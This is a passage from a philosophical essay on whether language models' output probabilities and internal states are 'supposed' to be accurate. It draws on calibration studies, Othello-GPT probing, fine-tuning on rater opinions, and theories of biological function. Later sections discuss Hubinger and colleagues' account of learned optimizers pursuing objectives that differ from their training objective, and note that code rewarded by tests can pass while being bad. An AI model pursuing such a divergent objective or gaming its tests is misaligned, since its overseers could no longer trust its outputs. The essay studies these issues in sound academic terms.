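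The idealized formula from OpenAI's experiments shows what this might do to the goldfish sentence. In that formula, training multiplies each word's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Suppose β is 0.2 and a word's score r is the share of judges who prefer it. If every judge looks up the answer and prefers "months", the probability of "seconds" falls from 0.6 to 0.01. The output is then nearly right about goldfish, though it no longer matches the original text.

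Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to views that make content depend on fine-tuning in this way. Suppose a base model already gives ideal answers, so fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The fine-tuned model and a backup of the base model are identical, yet on these views only the fine-tuned one would be about the world. Companies constantly copy networks, so Søgaard thinks we would soon face absurd cases in which some copies have meaning and others don't.

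The objection won't persuade a committed etiological theorist, because anyone who accepts that Swampman's heart has no function already accepts that identical things can differ in function. But it makes this consequence of the theory more concrete. Nobody will meet Swampman, whereas an engineer could easily have both files on one disk and forget which was which.

Grindrod mentions a further suggestion by Coelho Mollo and Millière, that a network can acquire new functions while processing a prompt. If a prompt lists several cities with their countries and then names another city, a network will often complete the pattern, although nobody trained it on that list. In the draft, they cite evidence that networks trained on sequences can carry out something like gradient descent while processing a single prompt. If a chatbot did this with facts about cities, some of its temporary patterns of activity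 might count as selected for fitting those facts. But completing the list is weak evidence of such selection, since a network that had already learned the countries could complete it without selecting anything.

### A board that the network never saw

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone can sometimes give a network functions that concern the world. People can express a single fact in thousands of sentences, so a network that memorized them all would need far more capacity than one that tracked the fact and worked out the sentences from it. Søgaard likewise observes that most language models can memorize only a small fraction of their training text, so they must guess the missing words some other way.

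The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A player turns over any line of the opponent's discs trapped between two of their own, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one disc. Legality therefore depends on the colours of the discs, but the lists give only the squares played, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3". Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorize, yet Othello-GPT usually gave legal moves a high probability.

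The program that read the board with an error rate of 1.7% was a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict one feature from a network's internal activity. A successful probe isn't enough to show that the network itself keeps track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activity might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello during its training and computed the board from the moves.

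When researchers edited the activity that the probe relied on, Othello-GPT's predictions changed to suit the altered board, although the list of moves was the same. Nanda and colleagues later found directions in the activity that corresponded to "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Shifting the activity for one square from "yours" to "mine" also changed the predictions to match.

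The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models* reports a later study that included Flan-T5 and LLaMA-2. Although both had already been trained on ordinary text, they didn't consistently outperform models that hadn't. A network apparently doesn't need to know any language to reconstruct the board from moves.

Training plausibly kept the patterns that track the board because tracking it helped to predict moves. But the board is unusual because its state follows from the moves and the rules, so a list of moves can determine it even if nobody has ever set out the discs. The connection between sentences about goldfish and actual goldfish is less strict. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are special for this sort of reason, and expect text prediction to have the same effect only in limited domains.

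Othello also makes it hard to distinguish the functions of the internal patterns and the outputs. Suppose a clerk with poor eyesight recorded all the games and often wrote "F" when a player had moved in column E. Tracking the real discs would help a network predict the clerk's lists, since the discs determine which moves the players could make. The network would then have to shift some of the probability of each move in column E to the corresponding move in column F. So training would favour internal patterns that were accurate about the board and outputs that were accurate about the clerk's record. An output that ignored his mistakes would have a higher loss, even if it matched the players' moves perfectly.

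A network that predicts biology papers well may need some internal pattern that tracks how long goldfish remember. It could use that pattern when the text resembles a biology paper and still give "seconds" a probability of 0.6 when it can't identify the writer. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about prediction, some internal states may be supposed to match the world, but the 0.6 is still supposed to match the text.

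For most topics, even the claim about internal states is hard to test, because text mirrors the world so closely. Williams discusses this difficulty in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, which considers networks whose internal activity has the same structure as something outside them. In one study, researchers could read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activity. In another, colour words that produced similar activity tended to name similar colours. But a network's activity might correspond to the world only because it corresponds to patterns in text that mirror the world, and those patterns could then explain the network's success on their own.

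Popular mistakes would help here too. Rome is slightly further north than New York, but many people assume it is well to the south. If most texts suggested the mistaken arrangement, researchers could check where a network's activity placed the two cities, and whether changing one city's position in that activity changed the network's answers. A correct arrangement would be some evidence that the network had combined scattered information into something more reliable than what people usually write, though not conclusive evidence, since some texts give the latitudes.

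### What raters believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the same family of theories but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the internal activity of base models represents how often words appear together (co-occurrence statistics), and that fine-tuning redirects representation toward the beliefs people express in texts and in their annotations of a model's outputs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes a related argument that does not rely on selection. It holds that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the training text and the feedback, and that those people can easily distort these truths.

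The goldfish judges show why this is a serious challenge. Suppose the company replaces them with judges who don't look anything up, and three quarters of them prefer "seconds". With the same formula and the same β, the probability of "seconds" rises from 0.6 to 0.95. The judges all sincerely meant to reward the truth, but the output is further from it than before. (It doesn't match the raters' opinions either, because this kind of training rewards popular answers and doesn't ask the network to estimate how popular they are.)

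The challenge gains support from considering what would have changed the corrections made in training. The judges would have made the same corrections if goldfish had been different but their own opinions had not, and different ones if only their opinions had changed. It seems to follow that states persisted because they matched the judges' opinions, and that matching the facts was at most a common side effect.

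Many philosophers are willing to say that a frog represents flies, even though its eyes respond to small dark moving things, which are only usually flies. Whether those things were really food affected which frogs survived, because a frog that swallows dirt gets no nourishment from it, however much it looked like a fly. In a language model's training, by contrast, nothing later corrects judges who approve of a falsehood.

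This difference shrinks if the judges are careful. When they look up each answer in a good encyclopedia, their opinions depend on the encyclopedia, which depends on biologists, whose findings depend on the fish. If goldfish had been different, the judges would probably have chosen differently. The facts then help to explain why some internal states persisted, just as pumping blood helps to explain why hearts persist, even though there are many steps in between. So it seems wrong to say that fine-tuning always directs a network towards beliefs, or always towards facts. If the judges work quickly and rely on what they already think, "what raters believe" is the better description. If they check carefully, there seems to be little reason to deny that the states have the function of tracking facts.

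Some later training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a particular answer. For example, engineers can train a network to write programs and reward it when a program passes a set of tests. People chose the tests, so a program can pass them all and still be bad. Even so, the outputs' target is passing the tests rather than matching anyone's beliefs.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system can be competent about the world without being directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned. That seems right about a chatbot's practical value. Someone could learn a lot about goldfish from an accurate survey of what biologists believe about them, even though the survey is about biologists.

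Laboratory methods can help identify an error once we know what a state is supposed to track. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a model that predicts a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether a probe classifies the model's activity as "plural". If it does, they can shift the activity to "singular" and see whether the model predicts the right verb. If the model then gets the verb right, it probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject as plural.

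But Millière and Buckner stress that this test needs a theory of content to supply the standard of correctness. Suppose researchers train one probe to detect true statements and another to detect widely accepted ones. If they use only statements like "Paris is in France", the two probes will learn the same thing. The researchers need statements on which truth and popular opinion differ, and even then they will find out only which of the two the activity follows, not which it ought to follow.

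Experimenters could learn more about what training selects by controlling both the facts and the reports of them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats small language models as laboratory organisms for theories about how representations are selected. Experimenters could similarly invent a thousand towns, write texts in which careless authors exaggerate each town's size and careful authors don't, and train a small network on those texts. If the network's internal activity tracked both the real and the exaggerated sizes, and the network used both in its predictions, that would support Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim in a domain less tidy than a board game.

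### Whether an old function survives new training

A chatbot's network first learns to predict text and then goes through further training, so it has more than one history of selection. The kind of further training partly determines what happens to a function that came from log loss.

Post-training often begins with instruction tuning, in which the network learns from examples of instructions and good responses. The penalty is usually still log loss, and only the text is different. If every example about goldfish memory uses "months", the loss is lowest when the network gives "seconds" a probability of 0. The outputs are still supposed to match a frequency, but now it is the frequency in the examples.

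Training on people's preferences replaces log loss with a reward. The usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model does not keep the old accuracy function in place, because it compares the outputs with the earlier model's outputs and not with any text. If the earlier model gave a probability of 0.9 to a token with a frequency of 0.7, the penalty holds the network close to 0.9, so it preserves the earlier model's mistakes along with the rest of what log loss produced.

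In *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it recently. Some fish whose ancestors moved into dark caves have eyes that no longer work. If a trait's whole history counts, the eyes are still for seeing and fail at it. On Godfrey-Smith's theory, they no longer have that function, because selection has not favoured fish that can see for a very long time. This fits how biologists describe such organs, which they call vestigial rather than defective.

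The theory implies that a chatbot can lose a function that log loss gave it. If the company now selects only for answers that people like, matching text frequencies remains a function only where it helps produce such answers. It probably helps with grammar, since people dislike garbled sentences. In a chatbot that answers yes or no and draws its answer at random, matching the frequency makes the answers worse, as we saw, so it would no longer be a function there.

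It is hard to say what counts as recent selection for a network, since engineers may leave its weights unchanged for months while millions of people use it. Hearts wouldn't lose their function if no animal died of a bad heart this week, so a pause in selection can't be enough to end a function. Otherwise, all the functions that came from training would disappear the day it ended. We naturally measure recency in generations for animals, and the closest equivalent for a finished network is the last round of selection that shaped it or led the company to keep it. For a base model, that round was usually text prediction, so its outputs would keep the function of matching text, while a chatbot's last round usually involved ratings, tests or customers.

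A theorist who counts the whole history will say that the chatbot's outputs still have the old function alongside the new ones. Garson's example of the brain's reward system, in which evolution and learning favour different things, suggests that old and new functions can conflict. But for chatbots, Godfrey-Smith's theory seems more useful. An earlier stage of training favoured "seconds" 60% of the time, but that would be an odd reason to call "months" an error.

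### Measurements of calibration

If log loss had been keeping probabilities matched to frequencies, we would expect the match to get worse once engineers stopped using log loss. We can check this by measuring calibration. Researchers usually group a model's answers by the probability it gave them, then compare the average probability in each group with the share of answers that were right. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

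OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a well-known early example of calibration getting worse after post-training. On part of a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the model's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) before post-training to 0.074 (7.4 points) afterward. Later models may behave differently because companies have changed their post-training methods.

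The base model had learned only to predict text, yet its probabilities matched how often the answers were correct. When a text contains an exam question followed by an answer, the answer is usually right, so matching the text is nearly the same as matching the facts. The result therefore can't show which of the two the probabilities were supposed to match. On questions like the one about goldfish, a model perfectly calibrated about text would be badly calibrated about the world.

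*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model should be well calibrated in a certain sense. Suppose the outputs to which a network assigns fairly high probability have a total probability higher than their share of the training text. Scaling those probabilities down slightly, and the others up, would reduce log loss. Training should already have made such a simple change, so the gap should be small in a well-trained base model.

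They also show that calibration doesn't prevent falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern that a network could learn, so a network that has seen a birthday only once will often have to guess.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more confident than some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected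 score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is higher than the zero points for "I don't know" only if p is above 0.75.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a proper score to the reward. The model writes an answer and then states its confidence as a number. Its reward is one point for a right answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, ordinary training for right answers left an expected calibration error of 0.37, compared with 0.03 under the new reward, and the share of right answers was almost the same.

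Log loss would have been a bad choice here, although it is strictly proper too. A model with a 50% chance of being right would get an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 if it stated its confidence correctly. It could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. So a strictly proper score can make stated confidence accurate while encouraging wrong answers.

These results suggest that the score used in training affects whether probabilities match frequencies. GPT-4's calibration got worse when its training turned to other goals, and calibration was much better when Damani and colleagues rewarded it. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the GPT-4 figures concern the network's own probabilities for answers, while Damani and colleagues measured numbers a model wrote out. But an etiological theorist needs evidence of this sort, since calibration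 can't be a selected effect unless it affected what training kept.

Calibration alone can't establish a function, however. The number of rings in a tree trunk closely matches the tree's age, but the rings aren't supposed to match it, and a tree that fails to form a ring in a drought hasn't made a mistake. A randomly generated copy of the base model would be just as well calibrated, but it would have no history that could give its outputs the function of being accurate. To decide whether a well-calibrated output has an accuracy function, we need to know why it is calibrated, or what someone wants it for.

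For the same reason, poor calibration is a malfunction only if the outputs were supposed to be calibrated. If GPT-4's outputs kept the function that log loss gave them, the rise in calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074 means that they came to perform it less well. On Godfrey-Smith's theory, they may have lost that function, in which case the higher error is not a malfunction, just as blindness is not a malfunction in a cave fish. If a developer builds a medical product that shows the probabilities to doctors, those probabilities are supposed to match how often the diagnoses are right, whatever happened in training, because the developer relies on them for that.

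## Whether an accuracy function is the model's own aim

Doctors rely on thermometers in the same way. A thermometer's function is to give accurate readings, but accuracy isn't its own aim, because when it gives a wrong reading it wasn't trying to give a right one.

A person can aim at accuracy. Suppose a gardener wants to know whether the night air will kill her seedlings, and notices that her thermometer hangs beside a warm kitchen vent. She moves it to get an accurate reading, uses that reading to decide what to do, and will lose the seedlings if it misleads her. None of this is true of the thermometer. A language model with an accuracy function might be like the thermometer in all these respects, or only in some.

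### Who uses the probabilities

Millikan requires a representation to have a consumer, a mechanism that uses the representation and depends on its correctness to succeed. Grindrod illustrates her theory with the honeybee dance. Features of the dance correspond to the location of nectar, and the bees that watch it fly there. These bees are the dance's consumers because they find no nectar if the dance is wrong.

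While a base model is in training, only the loss calculation uses the probabilities it outputs, and the calculation works just as well when they are wrong. If the model outputs an overconfident 0.9 instead of 0.7, the calculation still gives the correct penalty for 0.9. The training program as a whole does need accurate outputs to succeed, but only in the way that a teacher needs pupils to give right answers, without relying on them to find out what the answers are.

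When the model generates text, sampling code uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes sampling as a weighted lottery, in which a token with a probability of 0.7 is drawn seven times in ten. If the code's job is to produce text with the same frequencies as real text, it depends on accurate probabilities, since a token with an overconfident 0.9 would appear too often.

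But people often have the code change the probabilities before the draw. One setting, the temperature, is a number that the program divides every raw score by before applying softmax. If there are two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 raises the 0.7 to about 0.84, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.60. Low temperatures therefore make text more predictable, and high ones make it more varied. With another setting, top-p, the program draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.7 is the only one in the set, so it is always drawn. Someone who chooses a setting to make text more predictable or more varied needs the model to rank tokens sensibly, but doesn't need 0.7 to be the right number.

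In some applications, the probabilities clearly have consumers. The keyboard that offers a word only when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.8 will annoy people if the model is overconfident. But the program that applies the threshold is outside the model, as the gardener is outside the thermometer. An outside consumer can be enough to make something a representation, as the watching bees are for the dance, but it doesn't show that the representation's producer aims at accuracy.

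The patterns inside a network have much closer consumers, because each layer works on the previous layer's output. Goldstein and Levinstein use the prompt "I ate these", after which a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change the model's activity for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes the more likely word, later layers must have been using that activity. Those layers predict the right word only if the activity correctly marks "these" as plural. The 0.7 has no such consumer, because it comes after the last layer.

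Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a higher standard for one demanding kind of representation. Later operations must be sensitive to what a state is about, not just to its position in a space of statistical patterns. A mistake must also count as a failure within the system's own organization, not only in an observer's judgement. The editing experiment doesn't show that the model meets either condition. Later layers might respond to the activity for "these" only as a summary of which words tend to follow it. And if a finished model wrongly marks "these" as singular, there may be nothing in the model that registers the mistake.

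Wu's point about failure also distinguishes the gardener from her thermometer. She can discover that a reading was wrong and treat it as a problem, while the thermometer's error is a problem only for her. The training program corrects a network's errors, but once engineers stop training, an overconfident probability of 0.9 doesn't change the weights, even if a user complains about it.

### What the model reads of its own output

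One might reply that a model does use its own outputs whenever it generates text. In Keeling and Street's example, someone asks a model who directed the film *Fight Club*, and the sampling code draws "David". The code adds "David" to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and may then draw "Fincher". So the model's later outputs depend on its earlier ones, and a bad early choice can spoil the rest of the answer.

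But the model receives the token as input without its probability. Suppose a forecaster puts seven cards marked "rain" and three marked "dry" in a hat, draws one, and sends only that card to a farmer. The farmer may act on the card, but he isn't using the forecast, because he can't tell whether the hat held seven "rain" cards or two.

The reply is partly right. When a network processes a later token, it can draw on its own internal activity at earlier ones. If a pattern in that activity indicates that a name is doubtful, it might affect what the model writes several words later. The network would then be using its own uncertainty, but through an internal pattern rather than the final probability.

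A model can also write down how confident it is and then read what it wrote. Suppose a chatbot answering a history question writes that it is 60% sure of a date, and so looks the date up. If it had written 95%, it might have kept a wrong date. Later steps in the same process are therefore consumers of the written figure, and their success depends partly on its accuracy. But the written figure is a different number from the probabilities of the tokens that spell it out.

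Engineers could give those probabilities a consumer too, by writing a program that searches the web whenever the model's most probable answer has a probability below 0.8. An overconfident 0.9 would then prevent a search that was needed. We could count the search program as part of the model or as separate from it, and engineers may have no reason to care which.

Whether a model has a built-in consumer, a part that uses its representations, matters less than one might expect to whether accuracy is the model's own aim. A thermostat has one too. Its switch uses the temperature reading to turn the heating on, and the room gets too cold if the reading is too high. Yet few people would say that a thermostat aims at accurate readings.

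### Whether anything is at stake for the model

When a thermostat fails, the people in the room get cold, but nothing bad happens to the thermostat. Some philosophers think this is why its functions aren't really its own, and they look for functions in systems that have to keep themselves going.

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) develops such a theory. A heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen to the heart itself and to the other organs that keep it supplied. So pumping helps explain why this particular heart still exists, as well as why hearts evolved. On this account, a function is a contribution of this sort within a self-maintaining system, and the norm comes from how the system is organized now.

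These theories depend on organizational closure. According to *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024), a system has this closure if each of its processes is generated by another process in the system and helps to generate another. A closed system can still need energy and materials from outside, as every organism does.

A candle flame helps to keep itself going, but that isn't enough to give it an aim of its own. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, yet the flame doesn't make or repair the wick. A cell, by contrast, is surrounded by a membrane that holds in the chemicals it needs to make more membrane. *A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes organisms from flames on the ground that an organism helps to produce and maintain the structures its continued existence depends on. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) appeals to the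 same difference in arguing that artificial "agents" are not proper agents.

One way to find a part's function in such a system is to remove the part and see what happens to the rest. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) takes this test from the biologist Robert Rosen and applies it to pressure-sensitive channels in bacteria. These channels help a bacterium survive sudden changes in the concentration of its surroundings, so that is their function.

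Suppose we apply the test to a finished network by replacing all its outputs with random numbers. The weights stored on disk wouldn't change, because the network doesn't have to predict anything, or do anything at all, for them to persist. On an organizational theory, then, accuracy isn't a function that the network has by maintaining itself.

In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, Christensen and Bickhard explain norms in terms of the limits within which a part must behave for the whole organism to stay organized. They object that selection theories count mild short-sightedness as just as dysfunctional as total heart failure, since both depart from what evolution selected, even though short-sightedness may only be a nuisance to the animal and heart failure kills it. Log loss does distinguish small errors from large ones, but not by how much they threaten the network's organization,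 because a network with a high loss is no closer to breaking down than one with a low loss.

They also argue that selection can't be the original source of norms, because a mutation has to be useful before selection can favour it, and calling something useful already implies that it is good in some way. A selection theorist can answer that "useful" here only means that animals with the mutation leave more offspring, which is an ordinary causal fact. That answer seems sufficient. Their other complaint, that a history of selection makes no difference to what a thing does now, as Swampman illustrates, is harder to dismiss here. This may not matter for having a function, but we would expect an aim to make some difference to what its owner does.

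### Why it matters who does the keeping

One could object that models do survive by performing well. Companies pay for the electricity and servers that keep a good model running and copy it onto more machines. They withdraw models that customers dislike. If accurate outputs please customers, accuracy helps keep the model in use.

The usual view is that people keep the model running. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* recalls Ray Bradbury's stories about automated houses that go on washing dishes and making breakfast after a nuclear war has killed their owners. Making breakfast had helped a house survive only because the owners wanted good breakfasts and so had a reason to repair the house. Now that they are dead, it does nothing for the house.

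But this can't be the whole answer, because a sheepdog's survival also depends on what people want. Shepherds feed it because it herds well. But the shepherd only provides the food, and the dog itself digests it, heals its cuts and replaces its cells. Nothing in a network does this kind of work. Technicians replace the failed disks, and other programs copy the network.

Perhaps we should consider a larger system, such as a company that runs a chatbot. The chatbot brings in money, the money pays the staff who look after the servers, and the staff keep the chatbot running. If the company has closure in the required sense, the network's accuracy might contribute to the company as a heart's pumping contributes to an animal. Accuracy would then serve to keep the company going, and it would be odd to call it the network's own aim. Mossio and colleagues think their account is likely to cover artifacts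 as well as organs, but they leave artifacts for later work.

An AI system that sold weather forecasts and used the money to rent its own servers and hire people to repair them could come closer. Its forecasts would have to be accurate enough to sell, or it would stop running. It still wouldn't make its own chips, and it is hard to say how much this matters. Estrada (2018), in *Conscious enactive computation*, notes that a thermostat and the house it heats form a closed loop, but only at the scale of temperature control. The loop doesn't maintain the mechanism inside the thermostat, whereas organisms organize themselves at many scales, from the chemistry of their cells upward. Estrada asks how many levels of closure are enough, and the idea of closure doesn't seem to provide a number. If there is none, having something at stake may be a matter of degree.

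An aim probably doesn't have to serve its owner's survival either. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade aims to save his friends, and a historian can care about getting a date right when nothing in her life depends on it. An organizational theorist could reply that only creatures that maintain themselves can develop such aims. That may be true of every creature with aims that we know of, but it is a claim about how things come to have aims, not about what the historian is doing when she aims at the right date.

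### Selected for low loss, or pursuing it

The historian looks for evidence and changes her mind when she finds it. A network might be very accurate without doing anything like this. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it is optimized for, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so. The cap has no goal because it doesn't search for anything.

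"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. The networks it produces usually needn't be optimizers themselves. An image classifier, for example, has low error because training gave it weights that produce low error, and it can label a picture without comparing how much error each possible label would cause.

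The same seems to be true of a simple language model. To produce 0.7, the network passes the prompt through its layers once. It doesn't have to compare the expected losses of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The network that learned modular addition by going round a circle is a good example. Training selected it for low loss, but it learned a method for adding numbers, and loss is not part of that method.

If a trained network is an optimizer, its objective can differ from the one engineers used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a system to reach the door of a maze when all the doors happen to be red. A system that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will do equally well in training. The difference will appear only in a maze with a blue door and other red objects. Hubinger and colleagues compare this mismatch with people deciding not to have children, although natural selection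 favoured those who passed on their genes.

A chatbot could likewise state its confidence accurately without aiming at accuracy. Suppose engineers reward a chatbot for stating its confidence correctly, and all the hard questions in training happen to be long. A chatbot that states 60% for long questions and 95% for short ones may do very well in training, but it would also state 95% for a short, hard question. A chatbot that pursued accuracy would look for other signs that the question was hard.

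Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the process inside it, so we can't tell which kind of system we have from its good performance or from the fact that some objective fits its behaviour. As they point out, we can always say that a bottle cap maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They also admit that they don't know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for the kind of coherent objective that worries them. So a network that doesn't meet their definition might still have something worth calling an aim.

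Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network can carry out something like gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. If so, predicting text might involve a search for accuracy, because the network would be reducing its own errors on those examples. That would be closer to pursuing accuracy than anything the bottle cap does, though it would be limited to accuracy about the examples and would last only until the network finished with the prompt. To be searching for accuracy, the network would also have to represent the error in some way, not just behave as though it did.

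Goldstein and Levinstein looked for goals in the behaviour of language models. They thought the way models played games suggested the kind of planning that goes with beliefs and desires, but wasn't decisive, partly because a goal should produce stable behaviour. Their evidence came from models available in 2024, and newer ones may well differ.

### When an output has consequences

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because they learn to exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs. They learn from rewards over a series of interactions, so an output can be worth producing because of what it leads to. In supervised learning, a system learns to give better outputs to individual inputs. Both kinds of system learn to match their outputs to their inputs, which is enough for agency by Dretske's criteria.

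Training on text falls on the supervised side of this line. If the training text continues with "mat", the network's next input contains "mat" whatever probability the network gave the word. Its output of 0.7 therefore has no effect on the text it receives next, and it can't learn to use such effects. So even if the corrections give the 0.7 a function, as they might on Shea's theory, they don't make the base model an agent by Butlin's standard.

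A chatbot that is later trained with rewards has a better claim to having accuracy as its own aim. If the reward depends on the whole answer, the chatbot can learn to write out an intermediate step because doing so leads to a better ending. It might also learn to look something up when an internal pattern indicates doubt. The chatbot then begins to resemble the gardener, who wants an accurate reading for the sake of her seedlings and moves the thermometer to get one.

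An agent need not be aiming at accuracy. The gardener is also an agent when she sings to herself. What a chatbot learns to pursue depends partly on the reward, and rewards for right answers can favour overconfident outputs. A chatbot that looked up dates in order to get them right would be aiming at accurate answers about history, but it wouldn't necessarily be aiming to give the token "1815" a probability that matched a frequency.

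Researchers could test whether the chatbot pursues accuracy or follows a fixed habit by making its usual source of dates unreliable, showing it evidence of the errors, and providing a better source that it had never used in training. If the chatbot switched sources across many unfamiliar tasks, pursuit would be the better explanation. Researchers would also need to vary the reward for checking, since a chatbot might switch only because people have usually praised answers that cite a better source.

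### What it means for belief to aim at accuracy

Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth, and that credences, which are degrees of belief, aim at accuracy. This might describe an intention, as when a juror ignores her dislike of the defendant in order to reach the right verdict. It might instead describe a function, so that the mechanisms that form our beliefs are supposed to produce true ones, whether or not we are trying. Or it might state a norm that applies to beliefs as such, so that a false belief is incorrect whatever anyone intends and whatever the mechanism is for. The function reading could be true of a trained network if its history, or people's reliance on it, gave some of its states the function of being accurate. The norm would apply to a network only if it had beliefs or credences. The intention reading is the most demanding, since the network would have to pursue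 accuracy and not just achieve it.

Keeling and Street explain why it is a mistake to treat the 0.7 as a credence. If it were one, the norm would apply to it automatically. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, and it helps to explain what its owner does. A model assigns probabilities to tokens, so we would need a rule for getting from the tokens to the proposition, and the obvious rules fail.

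Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, other affirmative words such as "absolutely" 0.14, negative words 0.16, "probably" 0.12, and irrelevant words 0.08. If its credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 0.50, but this ignores the other ways of agreeing. Including them gives 0.64, but then the credences for and against the proposition add up to only 0.80. Dividing by that total gives 0.64/0.80 = 0.80. This still leaves out "probably", which expresses some confidence and surely ought to count. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine its probability with that of "Yes". The figures would also change if someone asked, "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the proposition is the same.

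Asking the model for its credence doesn't avoid the problem. The sampling code draws the reply at random, so the model might report 95% on one occasion and 80% on the next. If we asked a hundred times, the pattern of replies would still depend on the temperature and the sampling method. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and letting the code draw from the whole vocabulary, but they think we would still lack a good reason to believe that the resulting pattern reveals a credence. A model could also report well-calibrated figures by imitating how a well-calibrated person talks.

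None of this shows that models lack credences. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have them, and that credences might be the best explanation of some abilities, such as describing a space after moving through it by typed commands. Researchers have also trained probes that predict from a model's activity, better than chance, whether a statement is true. But that activity might be something other than a degree of confidence, even a desire, if the model's desires happened to line up with the truth. Keeling and Street therefore call the evidence inconclusive.

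If a model has credences, they are more likely to be internal states than output probabilities. An internal pattern that tracks how long goldfish remember might amount to a credence of 0.05 that they forget within seconds, even if the model gives "seconds" an output probability of 0.6. Log loss scores the 0.6 directly, but it affects the credence only to the extent that the credence helps predict text.
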